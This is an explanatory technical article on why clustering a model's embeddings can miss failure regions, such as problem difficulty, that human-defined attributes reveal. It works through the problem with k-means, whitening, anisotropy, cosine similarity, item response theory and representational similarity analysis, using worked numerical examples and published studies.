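# Why clustering a model's representations can miss failures that human-defined attributes reveal

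## Embeddings, clusters, failure regions and difficulty

Auditors look for the kinds of input on which a machine-learning model fails, since a single accuracy figure can hide them. In one common automatic method, software turns each test input into a list of numbers and groups inputs with similar numbers into clusters. The auditor then looks for clusters with many errors. An older method sorts the inputs by properties that people name, such as topic, school standard or difficulty. Clusters can miss a weakness that a human label exposes, though sometimes structure taken from the models themselves is a better guide to the failures than the human label.

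Suppose an auditor gives a language model 1,000 mathematics problems and it gets 200 of them wrong. Clustering splits the problems into five groups of 200: algebra, geometry, number theory, probability and calculus. Each group contains 100 easier and 100 harder problems, and the model misses 4 of the easier ones and 36 of the harder ones. Every cluster has an error rate of 20%, so an auditor who looks only at clusters will conclude that the model has no particular weak spot. Sorting the same problems by difficulty gives error rates of 4% and 36%. Finer clusters, such as triangles and circles within geometry, would not help if each kept the same mixture of easy and hard problems. Real data are messier than this hypothetical example, but averaging can hide failures in the same way, because comparing the error rates of groups only reveals differences between those groups.

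### Two sources of embeddings

An embedding, or representation, is the list of numbers a model uses to encode an input. The list usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, so each input becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions. Embedding geometry is the pattern of distances and directions among these points. Auditors tend to measure closeness by straight-line distance or by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embedding vectors and ignores their lengths.

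The embedding may come from the audited model itself. Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of activations for an input, and anyone with access to the network can save these vectors. A language model produces one vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) takes its embeddings from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, at the last few tokens of the prompt. At that point the model has processed the question but has not begun to answer.

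Alternatively, the auditor can use a separate text embedder, a network trained to place texts of similar meaning near one another. This needs only the wording of the tasks, so it works even when the auditor can't inspect the audited model. But the vectors don't depend on the audited model, so two models with opposite weaknesses will get the same clusters.

The choice of network changes which tasks count as neighbours. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) studied routing, which means deciding which of several language models should answer a query. They compared a text embedder with the activations at layer 21 of a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each query in the RouterBench collection, they found the 100 nearest queries from other source benchmarks. With the text embedder, 76.4% of those neighbours shared the query's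 answer format (multiple choice or free form), compared with 99.9% with the activations. However, Qwen was not among the 11 models whose success they were predicting, so the activations did not come from a model being audited.

The similarity that a text embedder measures can also be rather shallow. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) includes a small test with physics statements that express the same misconception in different phrasings. The embeddings mostly grouped the statements by phrasing rather than by misconception.

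### From clusters to suspected failure regions

The best-known clustering method is k-means. The auditor chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every task ends up in some cluster, even if it resembles no other task. Because the procedure reduces squared distances to the centres, the properties along which the points spread most widely tend to determine the cluster boundaries.

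Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN instead identify clusters as dense regions of points separated by sparser ones. The auditor sets a minimum cluster size, and the number of clusters follows from the data. Isolated points, which can be numerous, are left out of every cluster as "noise". In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) ran HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 10 on 1,253 benchmark tasks, each failed by at least one leading model. Using vectors from a text embedder alone produced 15 clusters and left 45.2% of the tasks as noise, so a cluster-by-cluster audit would have skipped nearly half the tasks. Using vectors built mainly from each task's behavioural signature, the record of which models pass it and which fail it, produced 25 clusters and 3.0% noise. The comparison somewhat favours behavioural signatures, since many tasks share the same or nearly the same pass/fail record and will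 cluster together for that reason alone.

After clustering the tasks, the auditor runs the model on all of them, computes an error rate for each cluster and picks out the clusters with rates well above average. A person or a language model then reads the tasks in each of these clusters and tries to identify what they have in common. A failure region, or slice, is a group of inputs that share something and have an error rate well above average. Slice discovery is the automated search for such regions without labels supplied in advance. *The Spotlight* (d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues, 2022) states the premise of this approach, that inputs that resemble each other usually end up close together in a network's last hidden layer. If that holds, and if failures resemble each other, then failures should be close together too.

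A cluster with a high error rate is only a suspected weakness, because the errors could be due to chance. A model with a uniform 20% error rate will still get 7 or more wrong in about 9% of random batches of 20 tasks, so an audit that flags such results across 25 clusters of that size would raise about two false alarms on average. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an audit that also examines where a weakness stops. It clusters the failures using a separate text embedder, which receives the question and information about the error. It then pairs failures at the edge of each cluster with the nearest tasks that the model got right, and uses the contrast to describe the boundary.

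Two numbers measure how serious a group is. Its error rate is the share of its tasks that the model gets wrong, and its coverage is the share of all the model's wrong answers that fall in the group. In the example above, the harder half of the problems has an error rate of 36% and a coverage of 90% (180 of the 200 errors), while each topic cluster has an error rate of 20% and a coverage of 20%. Both numbers are needed, because the full set of problems has a coverage of 100% but is useless as a warning, and a single failed problem has an error rate of 100% but accounts for only one of the 200 errors.

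Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, applied this pair of criteria to human-defined labels. They set the threshold at an error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones) of 0.5, which is the same as an error rate of one third. One of their datasets, MathCAMPS, had 4,900 mathematics problems labelled with 49 school standards. For GPT-4o, one standard exceeded the threshold and held 11.2% of the model's errors, whereas an even spread would put about 2% in each standard. For the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, five standards exceeded it and together held 37.6% of the errors. Failure regions that match human-defined labels therefore exist in such data, at least for those models, so it makes sense to ask whether clustering can find them.

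### Human difficulty and model difficulty

"Difficulty" has two meanings here, and much of the later evidence depends on distinguishing them. Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, and its simplest measure is the share of people who get the task wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) provides this share for 339 mathematics items from the Korean university entrance examination, which has roughly half a million examinees a year. But the share depends on who took the test. A problem that 60% of olympiad contestants miss is much harder than one that 60% of an ordinary class misses.

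Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of items and the ability of solvers together, from the record of who solved what. Its common two-parameter form is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the solver's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong solvers from weak ones. Take a solver with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0 and a = 1.5. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Raise the difficulty to b = 2 and it drops to about 18%. When ability equals difficulty it is 50%, whatever the discrimination.

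The formula doesn't require human solvers, but an IRT score measures human difficulty only if people supplied the answers. A score fitted to language models' answers measures something else, and may not measure it very well. If an item's discrimination, a, is positive, the formula implies that more able solvers are more likely to get it right. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, fitted the formula to the answers of 112 language models and found many questions with a discrimination near or below zero. The fit was poor, since it predicted near-unanimous results on 42.5% of the questions when the models were unanimous on 2.7%. But a direct comparison, without any fitting, also showed that models with higher overall accuracy routinely missed questions that weaker ones had solved. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would explain some of this, but the pattern also appeared on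 GSM8K, a set of school word problems with free-form answers, where guessing helps much less.

Model difficulty is how hard a task is for one given model. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore sample K answers to each question and take the success rate

ŝ = (number of correct answers among the K samples) / K

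Model difficulty is then 1 − ŝ. This value can only be interpreted alongside the sampling settings, such as the temperature (how random the word choice is) and how much the model may reason before answering. It is also noisy when K is small. Lugoloobi and colleagues used K = 50 for their smaller models and K = 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, which takes more compute to run. On a question with a true success rate of 50%, five samples are all correct or all wrong one time in sixteen. The standard error is about 22 percentage points with five samples and 7 with fifty.

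*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) combines problems from six sources and has labels of both kinds. Every problem has a difficulty score between 0 and 1. A question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes scores 0.134, and one about the number of distinct integers that fit in a 16 × 16 table under certain restrictions scores 0.784. The origin of the scores differs from subset to subset.

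| Subset | Content | Whose results set the difficulty | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2H-AMC | 3,975 competition mathematics problems | People: share of students who solved each problem | IRT |
| E2H-Codeforces | 7,663 programming contest problems | People: contestants' submissions and ratings | Glicko-2 |
| E2H-Lichess | 76,763 chess puzzles | People: player and puzzle ratings | Glicko-2 |
| E2H-GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | Language models on a public leaderboard | IRT |
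| E2H-ARC | Natural science questions | Language models on a public leaderboard | IRT |
| E2H-Winogrande | Commonsense reasoning questions | Language models on a public leaderboard | IRT |

Glicko-2, a rating system from competitive games, treats each attempt as a match between solver and problem and allows for solvers who improve over time. For the subsets with model-derived scores, Ding and colleagues asked people which of two problems was harder and compared the majority view with the scores. The two agreed most on GSM8K. On ARC and Winogrande, many participants said they could not easily rank the pairs, so those scores may not reflect human difficulty. E2H-AMC is the most useful subset here because Lugoloobi and colleagues ran several models on its problems, which gives each problem both a human and a model difficulty.

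### Four explanations for a missed failure

At least four different problems can cause clustering to miss a weakness that a human label reveals, and they require different remedies.

The simplest explanation is that the embedding does not encode difficulty. An easy and a hard problem about triangles would then have nearly the same vector, and no clustering method could separate them. The usual way to check is to train a linear model, called a linear probe, to predict a label from the embedding. Probes have recovered human difficulty quite accurately from the activations of several language models, so this explanation is unlikely for those models. It remains possible for separate text embedders, though a failed probe would not prove it, because the embedding might encode difficulty in a form that type of probe cannot find.

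An embedding may also encode difficulty, but in a way that contributes little to distances. Torti and colleagues report results consistent with this. With their text embedder, 95.5% of a RouterBench query's 100 nearest neighbours came from the same source benchmark, compared with 29.6% for a random draw. They also measured each query's difficulty as the fraction of the 11 models that solved it. Within single topics, a query's difficulty differed by 0.246 on average from that of its ten nearest neighbours and by 0.257 from that of random queries, so the neighbours were only 4% closer in difficulty. On a second collection, SPROUT, they were 25% closer, although Torti and colleagues caution that finer subtopics, each with its own typical difficulty, could account for part of that.

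This is a matter of degree, and the auditor has some control over it. In *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) sorted 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark into 16 clusters, which followed the seven school subjects fairly closely (Cramér's V was 0.494, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). Within each subject, difficulty still varied between clusters by more than chance would explain, though with thousands of problems even slight variation can be statistically significant. They had instructed their text embedder to encode difficulty as well as content. When they used the same kind of embedding to predict how often a model in training would succeed, its predictions correlated with outcomes at 0.836 with the instruction and 0.583 without it.

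The embedding may instead encode how hard tasks are for humans, while the model's failures follow a different pattern. The clusters could then separate easy tasks from hard ones perfectly and still have equal error rates, as could groups sorted directly by human difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a shift in this direction when they raised the reasoning budget of GPT-OSS-20B. The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that a probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Sorting by model difficulty would address this, but it can easily become circular, because sorting tasks by how often the model fails on them always separates failures from successes. The sort reveals something new only if it predicts failures on tasks or models that weren't used to make it.

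Finally, clustering may find a group with a high error rate whose members have nothing in common that the auditor can describe. d'Eon and colleagues found that their smallest regions, at around 0.1% of the data, were too selective to have a recognisable theme. In principle, this case is easy to tell from the other three, because the clusters' error rates differ before anyone describes them. Many published comparisons don't check those error rates and score only the descriptions. Stringham and colleagues, for instance, had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how closely the output of several methods matched the failing school standards and subjects they already knew of, and the clustering method from earlier work never scored above 3.25. A low score could mean that the clusters were bad or that good clusters were badly described.

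## Theory: how difficulty can be encoded and still not shape the clusters

An embedding can encode difficulty accurately and still produce clusters that don't reflect it, because clustering adds up the differences between tasks over every direction of the space. A linear probe can read difficulty from a single direction.

### How distance adds up variance

Take two tasks with embeddings x and y in a space of d dimensions. The squared distance between them is

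‖x − y‖² = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²

The coordinates need not be the original entries of the vector. Any set of d perpendicular directions gives the same total, so one of them can be the direction along which the embedding encodes difficulty. For two tasks drawn at random, the average of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² is twice the variance of the tasks along direction i. The average squared distance is therefore

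2 × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_d)

where vᵢ is the variance along direction i. A direction that holds 1% of the total variance supplies 1% of the average squared distance, however much the property it encodes matters for the model's success.

K-means works with the same quantity, since it tries to minimise the average squared distance from each task to its cluster's centre. Splitting one group into two lowers that average by

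p(1 − p) × (distance between the two new centres)²

where p is the share of the group's tasks that go to one side. For two equal halves, the saving is a quarter of the squared distance between the centres. The centres can only end up far apart along a direction in which the tasks are spread out.

A linear probe used as a classifier tests whether a weighted sum of the coordinates, w·x + b, is above zero. It can give zero weight to every direction that carries no information about the label. Its accuracy then depends on how far apart the two groups lie along the remaining direction, relative to their scatter along it. If the difficulty direction shrank a hundredfold, a probe could use a weight a hundred times larger and make the same predictions, provided its training did not penalise large weights. But the direction's contribution to squared distances would fall by a factor of 10,000.

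### A worked example

Suppose an embedding places each topic around its own centre, far from all the others. Within a topic, tasks vary along 21 perpendicular directions. Twenty of these encode wording and format, and tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 along each one. The remaining direction encodes difficulty. Half of the tasks are easy and average −1 along it, and the other half are hard and average +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group.

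A probe that uses only the difficulty direction, with its threshold at zero, will be right about 97.7% of the time, because zero lies two standard deviations from either average. But the difficulty direction has a variance of only 1.25 (1 from the gap between the averages and 0.25 from the scatter around them), while the wording directions have a variance of 9 each, or 180 in total. Difficulty therefore accounts for 1.25 / 181.25, or about 0.7%, of the variance within a topic.

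Difficulty barely affects the distance between individual tasks. The squared distance averages 360.5 between two tasks of the same difficulty and 364.5 between two of opposite difficulty, while chance variation in wording gives it a standard deviation of about 114. Given a task and two others from its topic, one of the same difficulty and one of the opposite, the task of the same difficulty will be nearer only about 51% of the time.

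K-means does no better. Because the topics are far apart, a run with as many clusters as topics will give each topic its own cluster. If the auditor asks for more clusters, the algorithm has to split a topic, and it favors the cut that reduces squared error most. Cutting a bell curve through the middle puts the average of each half about 0.8 standard deviations from the center. For a wording direction, that distance is 2.39 units, so the cut reduces squared error by 2.39², or about 5.7 per task. For the difficulty direction, the distance is about 1 unit and the reduction is about 1.0. K-means will therefore split the topic by wording.

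| | Cut along a wording direction | Cut along the difficulty direction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of within-topic variance | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Average squared error before the cut | 181.3 | 181.3 |
| Average squared error after the cut | 175.5 | 180.2 |
| Model's error rate in the two halves | 35% and 35% | 11% and 59% |

The last row assumes a model that fails 10% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones. Apart from sampling noise, its error rate is then 35% in every topic and in every half that k-means makes by splitting on wording. The difficulty cut would have shown almost the full gap between 10% and 60%.

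Even if k-means happened to start with a topic divided by difficulty, the audit would not benefit, because the split would not last. Any real sample will contain some chance imbalance in wording, which tilts the dividing line slightly towards a wording direction. When the algorithm recomputes the centres and reassigns the tasks, this tilt grows by a factor of about 1.9, and it keeps growing on later rounds. A slight tilt from a wording split towards difficulty shrinks about sevenfold on each round.

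The numbers are invented, but similar patterns occur in real networks. Controlled experiments, described in the next section, have found that features a network computes equally well can differ greatly in variance. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes that recovered the human-annotated difficulty of mathematics problems, although low-dimensional plots of the activations did not clearly separate the difficulty levels.

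### When clustering does find difficulty

The argument holds only if difficulty varies little and is unrelated to whatever varies a lot. If either condition fails, clusters can reveal the weakness.

In the example, k-means with two clusters per topic would split by difficulty if the averages were at −2.4 and +2.4 instead of −1 and +1. Difficulty would still hold only about 3% of the variance within the topic, but a cut by difficulty would reduce the squared distances within clusters slightly more than a cut along any single wording direction. That is enough because k-means compares one cut with another, so difficulty doesn't have to outweigh all the wording directions together. The proportional rule for distances therefore slightly underestimates how easily k-means finds a property that falls into two well-separated groups.

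Difficulty can also be correlated with topic. Suppose 80% of the calculus problems are hard and 20% of the algebra problems are. With the same model, the calculus cluster has an error rate of 50% and the algebra cluster 20%, so a cluster audit would flag calculus. It would find many of the failures, but attributing them to calculus would be misleading, because the model does just as well on easy calculus as on easy algebra. A correlation with wording has the same effect. If hard problems tend to be longer and 70% of the problems in the longer half of a topic are hard, a split by length gives error rates of 45% for the longer half and 25% for the shorter half.

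Real benchmarks probably contain a good deal of this kind of correlation, which would explain why Liu and colleagues found that difficulty varied more between their clusters than it would by chance. Whether clusters hide a failure in a given dataset therefore has to be tested on that dataset. The theory only identifies what to check, which is how much the representations vary along the difficulty direction and how strongly that direction correlates with the directions of large variance.

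### More clusters, principal components and density

In the example, finding the missed failure by adding clusters would take far too many of them. Cutting a topic along one wording direction leaves the other nineteen as spread out as before, so the next cut along any of them still reduces the spread by 5.7. If each cut follows a single direction, a cut by difficulty becomes worthwhile only after all twenty wording directions have been cut, which takes 2²⁰, or about a million, clusters per topic. Long before that, each cluster would contain a single task, so its error rate would be either 0% or 100%.

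Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN would need an unrealistic number of tasks to separate the easy ones from the hard ones. The two groups form separate humps along the difficulty direction, but the sparse zone between them is too narrow to detect with a realistic number of tasks. If a topic contains 1,000 tasks, a typical task's nearest neighbour is around 10 units away, while the humps are only 2 units apart.

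Many auditors first compress embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the perpendicular directions of greatest variance and discards the rest. This can make the problem worse, because the directions that separate groups need not be the most variable ones. Within a topic, difficulty has the lowest variance of the 21 directions, so PCA would discard it first. Alfons, Archimbaud and colleagues (2022), in *Tandem clustering with invariant coordinate selection*, trace warnings about clustering after PCA back to 1983.

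### Whitening

Whitening rescales the space so that the tasks have a variance of 1 in every direction and no two directions are correlated. Ordinary distance after whitening equals Mahalanobis distance before it. In the example, whitening within a topic raises difficulty's share of the variance from 0.7% to 4.8% (1/21). Splitting the tasks by difficulty now removes 0.81 of variance per task, compared with 0.64 for splitting by wording, because difficulty has two peaks and wording has one, and a cut between two peaks removes more variance than a cut through the middle of one. With enough data, k-means could find the difficulty split.

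That success depends on easy and hard tasks forming two humps along the difficulty direction. Difficulty scores often vary by degree, and if tasks followed a bell curve along that direction too, the whitened topic would be a perfectly round cloud, with no direction different from any other.

The improvement from whitening also depends on having few directions. In the whitened example, a task of the same difficulty is nearer than one of the opposite difficulty about 58% of the time, up from 51%. With 1,000 wording directions instead of 20, the figure drops back to 51%. Alfons and colleagues state a general version of this result for mixtures of bell-shaped groups. As irrelevant dimensions accumulate, the average difference between the distance to a member of another group and the distance to a member of the same group stays bounded, while the random variation in that difference keeps growing.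 In the extreme case, when there are no more tasks than dimensions, whitening with the covariance of those same tasks generally places every pair at exactly the same distance. This case is plausible because embeddings often have thousands of dimensions and benchmarks often have only hundreds of tasks.

Some unsupervised methods search for group structure more directly. Alfons and colleagues propose invariant coordinate selection, which looks for directions in which two measures of scatter differ, ideally one of the spread within groups and one of the overall spread. They tested it on 850 points around one centre and 150 around another, 10 units away along the first of two variables. After they standardised the variables to equal variance, PCA could not favour the variable that separated the groups, and k-means on the first principal component missed them. K-means on the first invariant coordinate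 recovered them. A method like this might find a difficulty direction without any labels if the data form two humps along it, which is an exception to the pessimistic picture. But it would find the difference between multiple-choice and free-form questions just as readily, and Alfons and colleagues say it is poorly suited to high-dimensional data.

### Why the distance needs outside information

None of these methods addresses the fact that clusters from a separate text embedder are formed without using the audited model's errors. Such clusters match the model's failures only by luck or because someone chose the embedding with that kind of failure in mind, as Liu and colleagues did when they instructed their embedder to encode difficulty.

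The audited model's own activations are specific to that model, and training may have made some failure-related properties prominent in them. This gives an auditor some hope of finding failures by clustering, but difficulty need not be one of the prominent properties. The activations also encode everything else the model needs to produce text, including grammar, format and position, and all of it affects the distances between activations.

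A supervised metric supplies the missing information. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, uses labelled examples to find the direction with the highest ratio of variance between groups to variance within them. With difficulty labels, that ratio is 1 / 0.25 = 4 along the difficulty direction and zero along every wording direction. Projecting the tasks onto the difficulty direction and running k-means with two clusters would sort 97.7% of them correctly. Stretching the difficulty direction by a factor of 2.4, without discarding the others, would also be enough to make it the best direction along which to split a topic.

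An auditor who already has difficulty labels for every task can simply sort by them. A supervised metric is more useful when only some tasks have labels, or when the labels record which tasks models got wrong and the auditor wants to predict failures on new ones. The auditor then needs to test the metric on tasks that weren't used to fit it, as with a sort by model difficulty.

Yao and colleagues show how much supervision can change an embedding. They took a frozen text encoder, separate from the models under evaluation, and trained a small network on its output to predict which of 112 language models would answer each question correctly. They then built an "arithmetic" direction from three sets of mathematics questions and looked for the questions in other subjects that scored highest on it. With the raw encoder, the top virology question asked how many human polyomaviruses are known, which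 requires no calculation but has numbers as answer options. After training, a top-scoring virology question asked for the prevalence of a disease, given a city's population and its number of cases. Training had moved questions closer together when they required similar work from a solver. This does not always carry over to new material. When Yao and colleagues left a whole benchmark out of training, accuracy on it dropped, with especially large drops for PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

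### Dominant dimensions

The worked example spreads the nuisance variance evenly over twenty directions. Real embeddings are often much more lopsided, a property called anisotropy. A common measure is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of embeddings, which would be near zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five "rogue" dimensions out of 768 dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of four early transformer language models. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity between random words. After they removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones, so that dimension had determined almost entirely which words counted as similar. Euclidean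 distance behaved much the same way.

They then set dimensions to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that affected predictions most. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation, so a cluster audit on such activations would largely sort its inputs by these properties. In the worked example, adding one rogue direction with a standard deviation of 30 would reduce difficulty's share of the variance from 0.7% to about 0.1%, and k-means would split each topic along the rogue direction first.

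Newer models vary widely in how much of their variance a few components account for. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach values around 8,000, and that one or two principal components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in its middle layers. Llama-3-8B has no such extremes and needs hundreds of components to reach the same share. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of eight larger models. In most of these models, the outlier dimensions helped predict very common words such as "the". Setting them to zero in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model cut next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%, so they affected that model's behaviour, but they still reflected word frequency, which an auditor usually doesn't want to group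 by. However, these dimensions were selected for having consistently large values, and a value that is large but nearly constant has little effect on the distance between two inputs.

The same distinction makes average cosine similarity an unreliable warning sign. Adding the same large vector to every embedding pushes all the cosines towards 1 but leaves Euclidean distances, and hence the k-means clusters, unchanged. Conversely, *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) shows that penalising high average cosine during training shifted the mean of the embeddings but left their spread over the directions as uneven as before.

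A better check is the share of total variance in the single most variable dimension. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, scoring each measure by how well it matched human-labelled sentence similarity, paraphrase and inference data. In the nine encoders where the top dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.001 in the other ten. The best alternatives in those nine limited the influence of any one coordinate, for example by comparing the rank order of the entries. The top dimension's share of variance predicted the gain with a correlation of 0.95, and removing the leading directions from the nine encoders eliminated nearly all of their gain.

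Eight of those nine were plain language models, while nine of the ten encoders trained specifically to produce embeddings were well spread. Dominant dimensions are therefore mostly a problem for auditors who cluster raw activations. One simple fix, which Timkey and van Schijndel recommend, is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. But an even spread does not make difficulty visible, as the worked example shows with its twenty equal wording directions. It also does not always improve the clusters. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites earlier work that found no reliable improvement in clustering from a more even spread, and an argument that an even spread and good clustering conflict. A conflict is plausible because well-separated groups create high variance along the directions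 between them, and evening out the variance shrinks those gaps.

### What cosine similarity leaves undetermined

Switching from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity does not avoid the variance argument. If all vectors have length 1, then

1 − cos(x, y) = ½ ‖x − y‖²

so both measures rank neighbours identically, as Bouhsine (2026) points out in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. Cosine distance, too, is a sum over directions in which the widely spread ones count most.

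A direction's spread is also an unreliable sign of its importance, because rescaling can change the spread without changing the model's predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Such a model makes the same predictions if one coordinate of every item vector shrinks tenfold and the matching coordinate of every user vector grows tenfold, but the cosine similarities between items change. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Shrinking the second coordinate tenfold raises it to 0.98, and shrinking the first instead lowers it to −0.98. If the first coordinate stood for topic and the second for difficulty, an easy and a hard task on the same topic could look nearly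 identical or nearly opposite depending on the scaling, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

Steck and colleagues prove that one common training objective doesn't determine this scaling, while another, which penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, does. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. Something similar could well happen inside a language model. It could encode difficulty with small activations and read it with large weights, or the reverse, and give much the same answers. Normalisation layers limit the length of the activation vector, but they don't determine how that length is divided among directions.

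Bouhsine replies that the training is at fault, not cosine similarity. Holding the vectors at length 1 during training prevents the arbitrary rescaling, but normalising them afterwards does not undo it. Many modern text embedders are trained on normalised vectors, so the objection is much weaker for them than for raw activations. Still, removing the arbitrariness only ensures that the distances reflect the training objective. For most text embedders that objective is similarity of meaning, and an easy and a hard question about triangles are similar in meaning, so the embedder may place them close together.

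### Difficulty as length

Cosine similarity can also discard difficulty outright. The embedding that Yao and colleagues train, called joint-embedding item response theory (JE-IRT), makes this easy to see because it gives difficulty a fixed place. Each question has a vector Q and each language model has a vector M in the same space, and the predicted chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(M·Q/‖Q‖ − ‖Q‖)))

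The term M·Q/‖Q‖ is the length of the model's vector measured along the question's direction, and it corresponds to ability in ordinary IRT. The question's direction therefore represents the kind of ability the question requires, which broadly tracks its subject. The length of the question's vector, ‖Q‖, corresponds to difficulty.

Suppose a model's vector is (3, 0). Its predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, on a question at (1, 0) and 12% on a question at (5, 0). The two question vectors point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1 and any clustering based on cosine will treat them as the same point. A third question, with length 1 and at 60 degrees to the others, has a predicted success rate of 62%. Its cosine similarity to the first is 0.5, so clustering would separate it from the first question more readily than it would the second, even though its success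 rate is much closer to the first question's.

The trained vectors do follow this design. When Yao and colleagues sorted questions into 20 groups by vector length, average accuracy across the language models fell almost without exception from the shortest group to the longest. Length alone distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.77, meaning that if one question a model got wrong was paired at random with one it got right, the wrong one had the longer vector about three times in four. However, they scaled every vector to length 1 before running k-means on the MMLU questions. This suited their purpose of comparing the clusters with the 57 human-defined subjects, which the clusters matched only partially. But the scaling also removed the part of the embedding built to hold difficulty, so those clusters provide little evidence about whether model-derived structure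 can find hard questions.

Without the rescaling, the clusters could follow difficulty instead of subject. Two easy questions of length 1 on unrelated subjects, at right angles to each other, are about 1.4 units apart, while the easy and hard questions on the same subject, at (1, 0) and (5, 0), are 4 units apart. Ordinary k-means would therefore tend to group easy questions from all subjects near the origin and put the hard ones in separate groups farther out.

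JE-IRT encodes difficulty in a vector's length only because its formula puts it there, and it measures difficulty for the 112 language models, not for people. An ordinary text embedder that outputs vectors of length 1 can encode difficulty only in their direction, which also has to encode everything else. Yao and colleagues' baselines suggest that difficulty has little influence on direction compared with other properties. Using a question's nearest neighbours in the raw encoder's space to predict whether a model would answer it correctly was right 71.5% of the time. Predicting the most common outcome for the question's benchmark was right 71.1% of the time, so the distances added very little to knowing which benchmark the question came from.

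## Controlled experiments: what similarity analysis detects when the features are known

The worked example used made-up numbers. To test whether training produces representations that encode a feature that clustering misses, researchers have trained networks to compute features they chose. The researchers can then confirm that a network computes every feature and measure how much each one contributes to the distances between inputs. Most of these experiments compare tables of distances instead of running k-means, but both methods tend to miss a feature that barely affects the distances.

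### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of items are close together in both. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method to relate brain recordings to computational models. Comparing the two directly is difficult because the measurement points in a brain scan have no obvious counterparts among a model's units. RSA avoids this problem by comparing distances between items, which can be computed for any system that responds to the items.

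*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets out the procedure. The researcher presents the same items to both systems and records the pattern of activity each item produces. For every pair of items, the researcher calculates how different the two patterns are, often as the straight-line distance or as one minus their correlation. These values form a dissimilarity table with a row and a column for each item. With 100 items, the table has 4,950 distinct pairs.

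The last step is to correlate the two tables, pair by pair. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs in each table. Spearman's correlation, for instance, replaces each dissimilarity with its rank and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. One of the tables can come from people's judgements or from a hypothesis. To test whether a model groups problems by topic, for example, a researcher can write a table with 0 for every pair of problems on the same topic and 1 for every other pair.

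### A four-item example

Suppose a model encodes each of four problems (easy algebra, hard algebra, easy geometry and hard geometry) with two numbers. The first is 0 for algebra and 10 for geometry, and the second is 0 for easy and 1 for hard. If distance is the sum of the differences, a change of topic adds 10 and a change of difficulty adds 1.

| Pair | Distance in the model | Topic table | Difficulty table |
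|---|---|---|---|
| Easy algebra, hard algebra | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy geometry, hard geometry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy algebra, easy geometry | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard algebra, hard geometry | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Easy algebra, hard geometry | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard algebra, easy geometry | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation between the model's distances and the topic table is about 0.87. With the difficulty table it is exactly 0, because the pairs that differ in difficulty are the two closest and the two farthest apart. Their average rank is 3.5, the same as for the pairs that match. Yet the model does encode difficulty, and its second number is enough to sort the problems by difficulty without error.

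Nili and colleagues prefer a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, when a table contains many ties, as these two do. Tau-a is 0.53 for topic, the highest score possible for a table with that many ties, and again 0 for difficulty.

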